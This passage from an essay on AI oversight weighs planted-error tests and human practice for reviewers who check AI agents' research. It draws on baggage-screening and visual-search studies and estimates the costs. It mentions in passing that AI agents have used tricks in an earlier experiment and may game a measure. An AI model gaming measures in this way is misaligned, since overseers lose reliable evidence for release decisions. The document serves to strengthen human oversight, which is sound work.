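### Errors that are too easy or too familiar

The catch rate is misleading if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, after a correction for how the researchers had chosen the images. Some images showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

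Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the test images. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not calculate the second figure, but they conclude that the test probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. Even the results for realistic images may be a poor guide to how well screeners would catch determined attackers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That rate comes from another setting, so comparing it with the airport's results doesn't show how inaccurate the airport's test was.

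The test is better at comparing screeners with each other. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who catch more of the planted images also do better in a certification exam. A research team could use planted errors to find out who needs more practice, but it shouldn't report the 70% in a safety assessment as the share of real errors its reviewers catch.

The effect could be larger in research. If eight of the team's 20 planted errors were obvious, such as a table that doesn't add up, and the reviewers caught all eight, they caught only six of the 12 subtle ones. Faults from the agents' earlier work would be more realistic than invented ones, but the team can only reuse faults that somebody has found. It can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. The agents' tricks in the weak-teacher experiment were once errors of that kind.

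Planted errors can also change what reviewers look for. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting some would help. Students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In an earlier experiment, when all the planted targets were the same letter, students became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students with planted targets looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not examine more shapes overall. If a research team planted only statistical mistakes, its reviewers might get better at finding those but no better at noticing a circular measure.

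Planting errors is also no substitute for a second reviewer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested both methods in a laboratory version of cancer screening. Either two people read each image, or one person read it and used the time saved to read images with planted targets. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but probably raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from images without. They also took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds when no targets were planted. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics.

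Both experiments used far more planted targets than a research team could manage. Becker and colleagues added 50 to every 150 ordinary trials, and Chen and Howe added roughly 70 to every 100. A team that plants 20 errors a year can learn something about its reviewers, but the planting itself probably won't make them more alert.

### The cost and who pays it

By a rough estimate, these practices would take Ana, Ben and Chloe about a tenth of their working time. Half a day without AI every two weeks is 5% of each person's time, although some of that work also checks real results. An hour a week for explanations and handovers adds about 2.5%. Planting 20 errors a year adds about 3.5%, or 180 hours across the team, if each error takes three hours to write and each of the three people spends two hours reviewing it.

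Most of this work would fall to the most experienced people, because they are the ones who can write a realistic error or tell whether an explanation is right. They would publish less, while much of the benefit would go to people who join later and to anyone affected by the release decision. A manager who judges researchers only by their output would penalise them for doing this work.

Companies face a similar problem. An AI developer that adopts these practices voluntarily gives up research time that its competitors keep, and will be tempted to drop them before a deadline. Airports have less reason to skip testing their screeners with planted images, because many countries require the tests and an airport therefore gains no advantage over its neighbours by skipping them. An AI developer should at least budget time for these practices explicitly in its safety assessments, so that individual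 researchers don't have to find it in their own schedules.

A team can save effort by concentrating on the judgements that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues identify four that people still mostly make in the early stages of automation: whether a result applies outside the experiment, whether a model is gaming a measure, whether the experiments cover enough situations, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. If a claim would change the release decision and no rerun or proof checker could show it to be wrong, two people should be able to explain it and both should get regular practice, which is unnecessary for something like a plotting script.

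But small steps can affect these large judgements. Discarding 100 unfinished answers looked like routine cleaning, and nobody would have put it on a list of important judgements. So the team should also pick a few ordinary steps at random each month and ask somebody to explain them.

### Whether people will still catch anything

Human checking may soon add too little to justify the effort of keeping people in practice. AI checkers are improving quickly. Bowkis and colleagues also think people may be unable to follow some kinds of argument at all, and practice would not help a reviewer with those.

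Suppose agents produce 500 analyses a year, 25 contain a serious fault, and AI reviewers catch all but one. If people catch 40% of what the AI reviewers miss, they will find two more faults in five years. By the estimate above, the four practices would take about 20 months of one person's work over those five years, in addition to the reviews themselves. That is too much work for two minor faults, but well worth doing if either fault would have led the company to release a dangerous model.

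A team can use planted errors to test whether people still catch mistakes that AI reviewers miss. It gives the same errors to the AI reviewers alone and to people, then counts how many of the AI's misses the people catch. Better AI reviewers miss fewer errors, so the team has to plant more of them. If the AI reviewers miss ten of 200 planted errors and people catch none of the ten, people might still catch as many as about a quarter of such misses in a larger sample. The test also covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, so it works best for tasks with clear right answers, where AI reviewers are already strong.

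Teams could therefore reasonably let human practice lapse on crisp tasks first, once a large test has shown that people catch nothing that AI reviewers miss. On hard-to-supervise tasks, nobody has a reliable count of what AI reviewers miss, so teams can't yet conclude that people are unnecessary. People who stay in practice may still miss faults in these tasks. But stopping practice too early is a worse mistake than stopping too late, which wastes some research time, because it may leave the team with nobody who can write a realistic planted error or tell whether a colleague's explanation is right.
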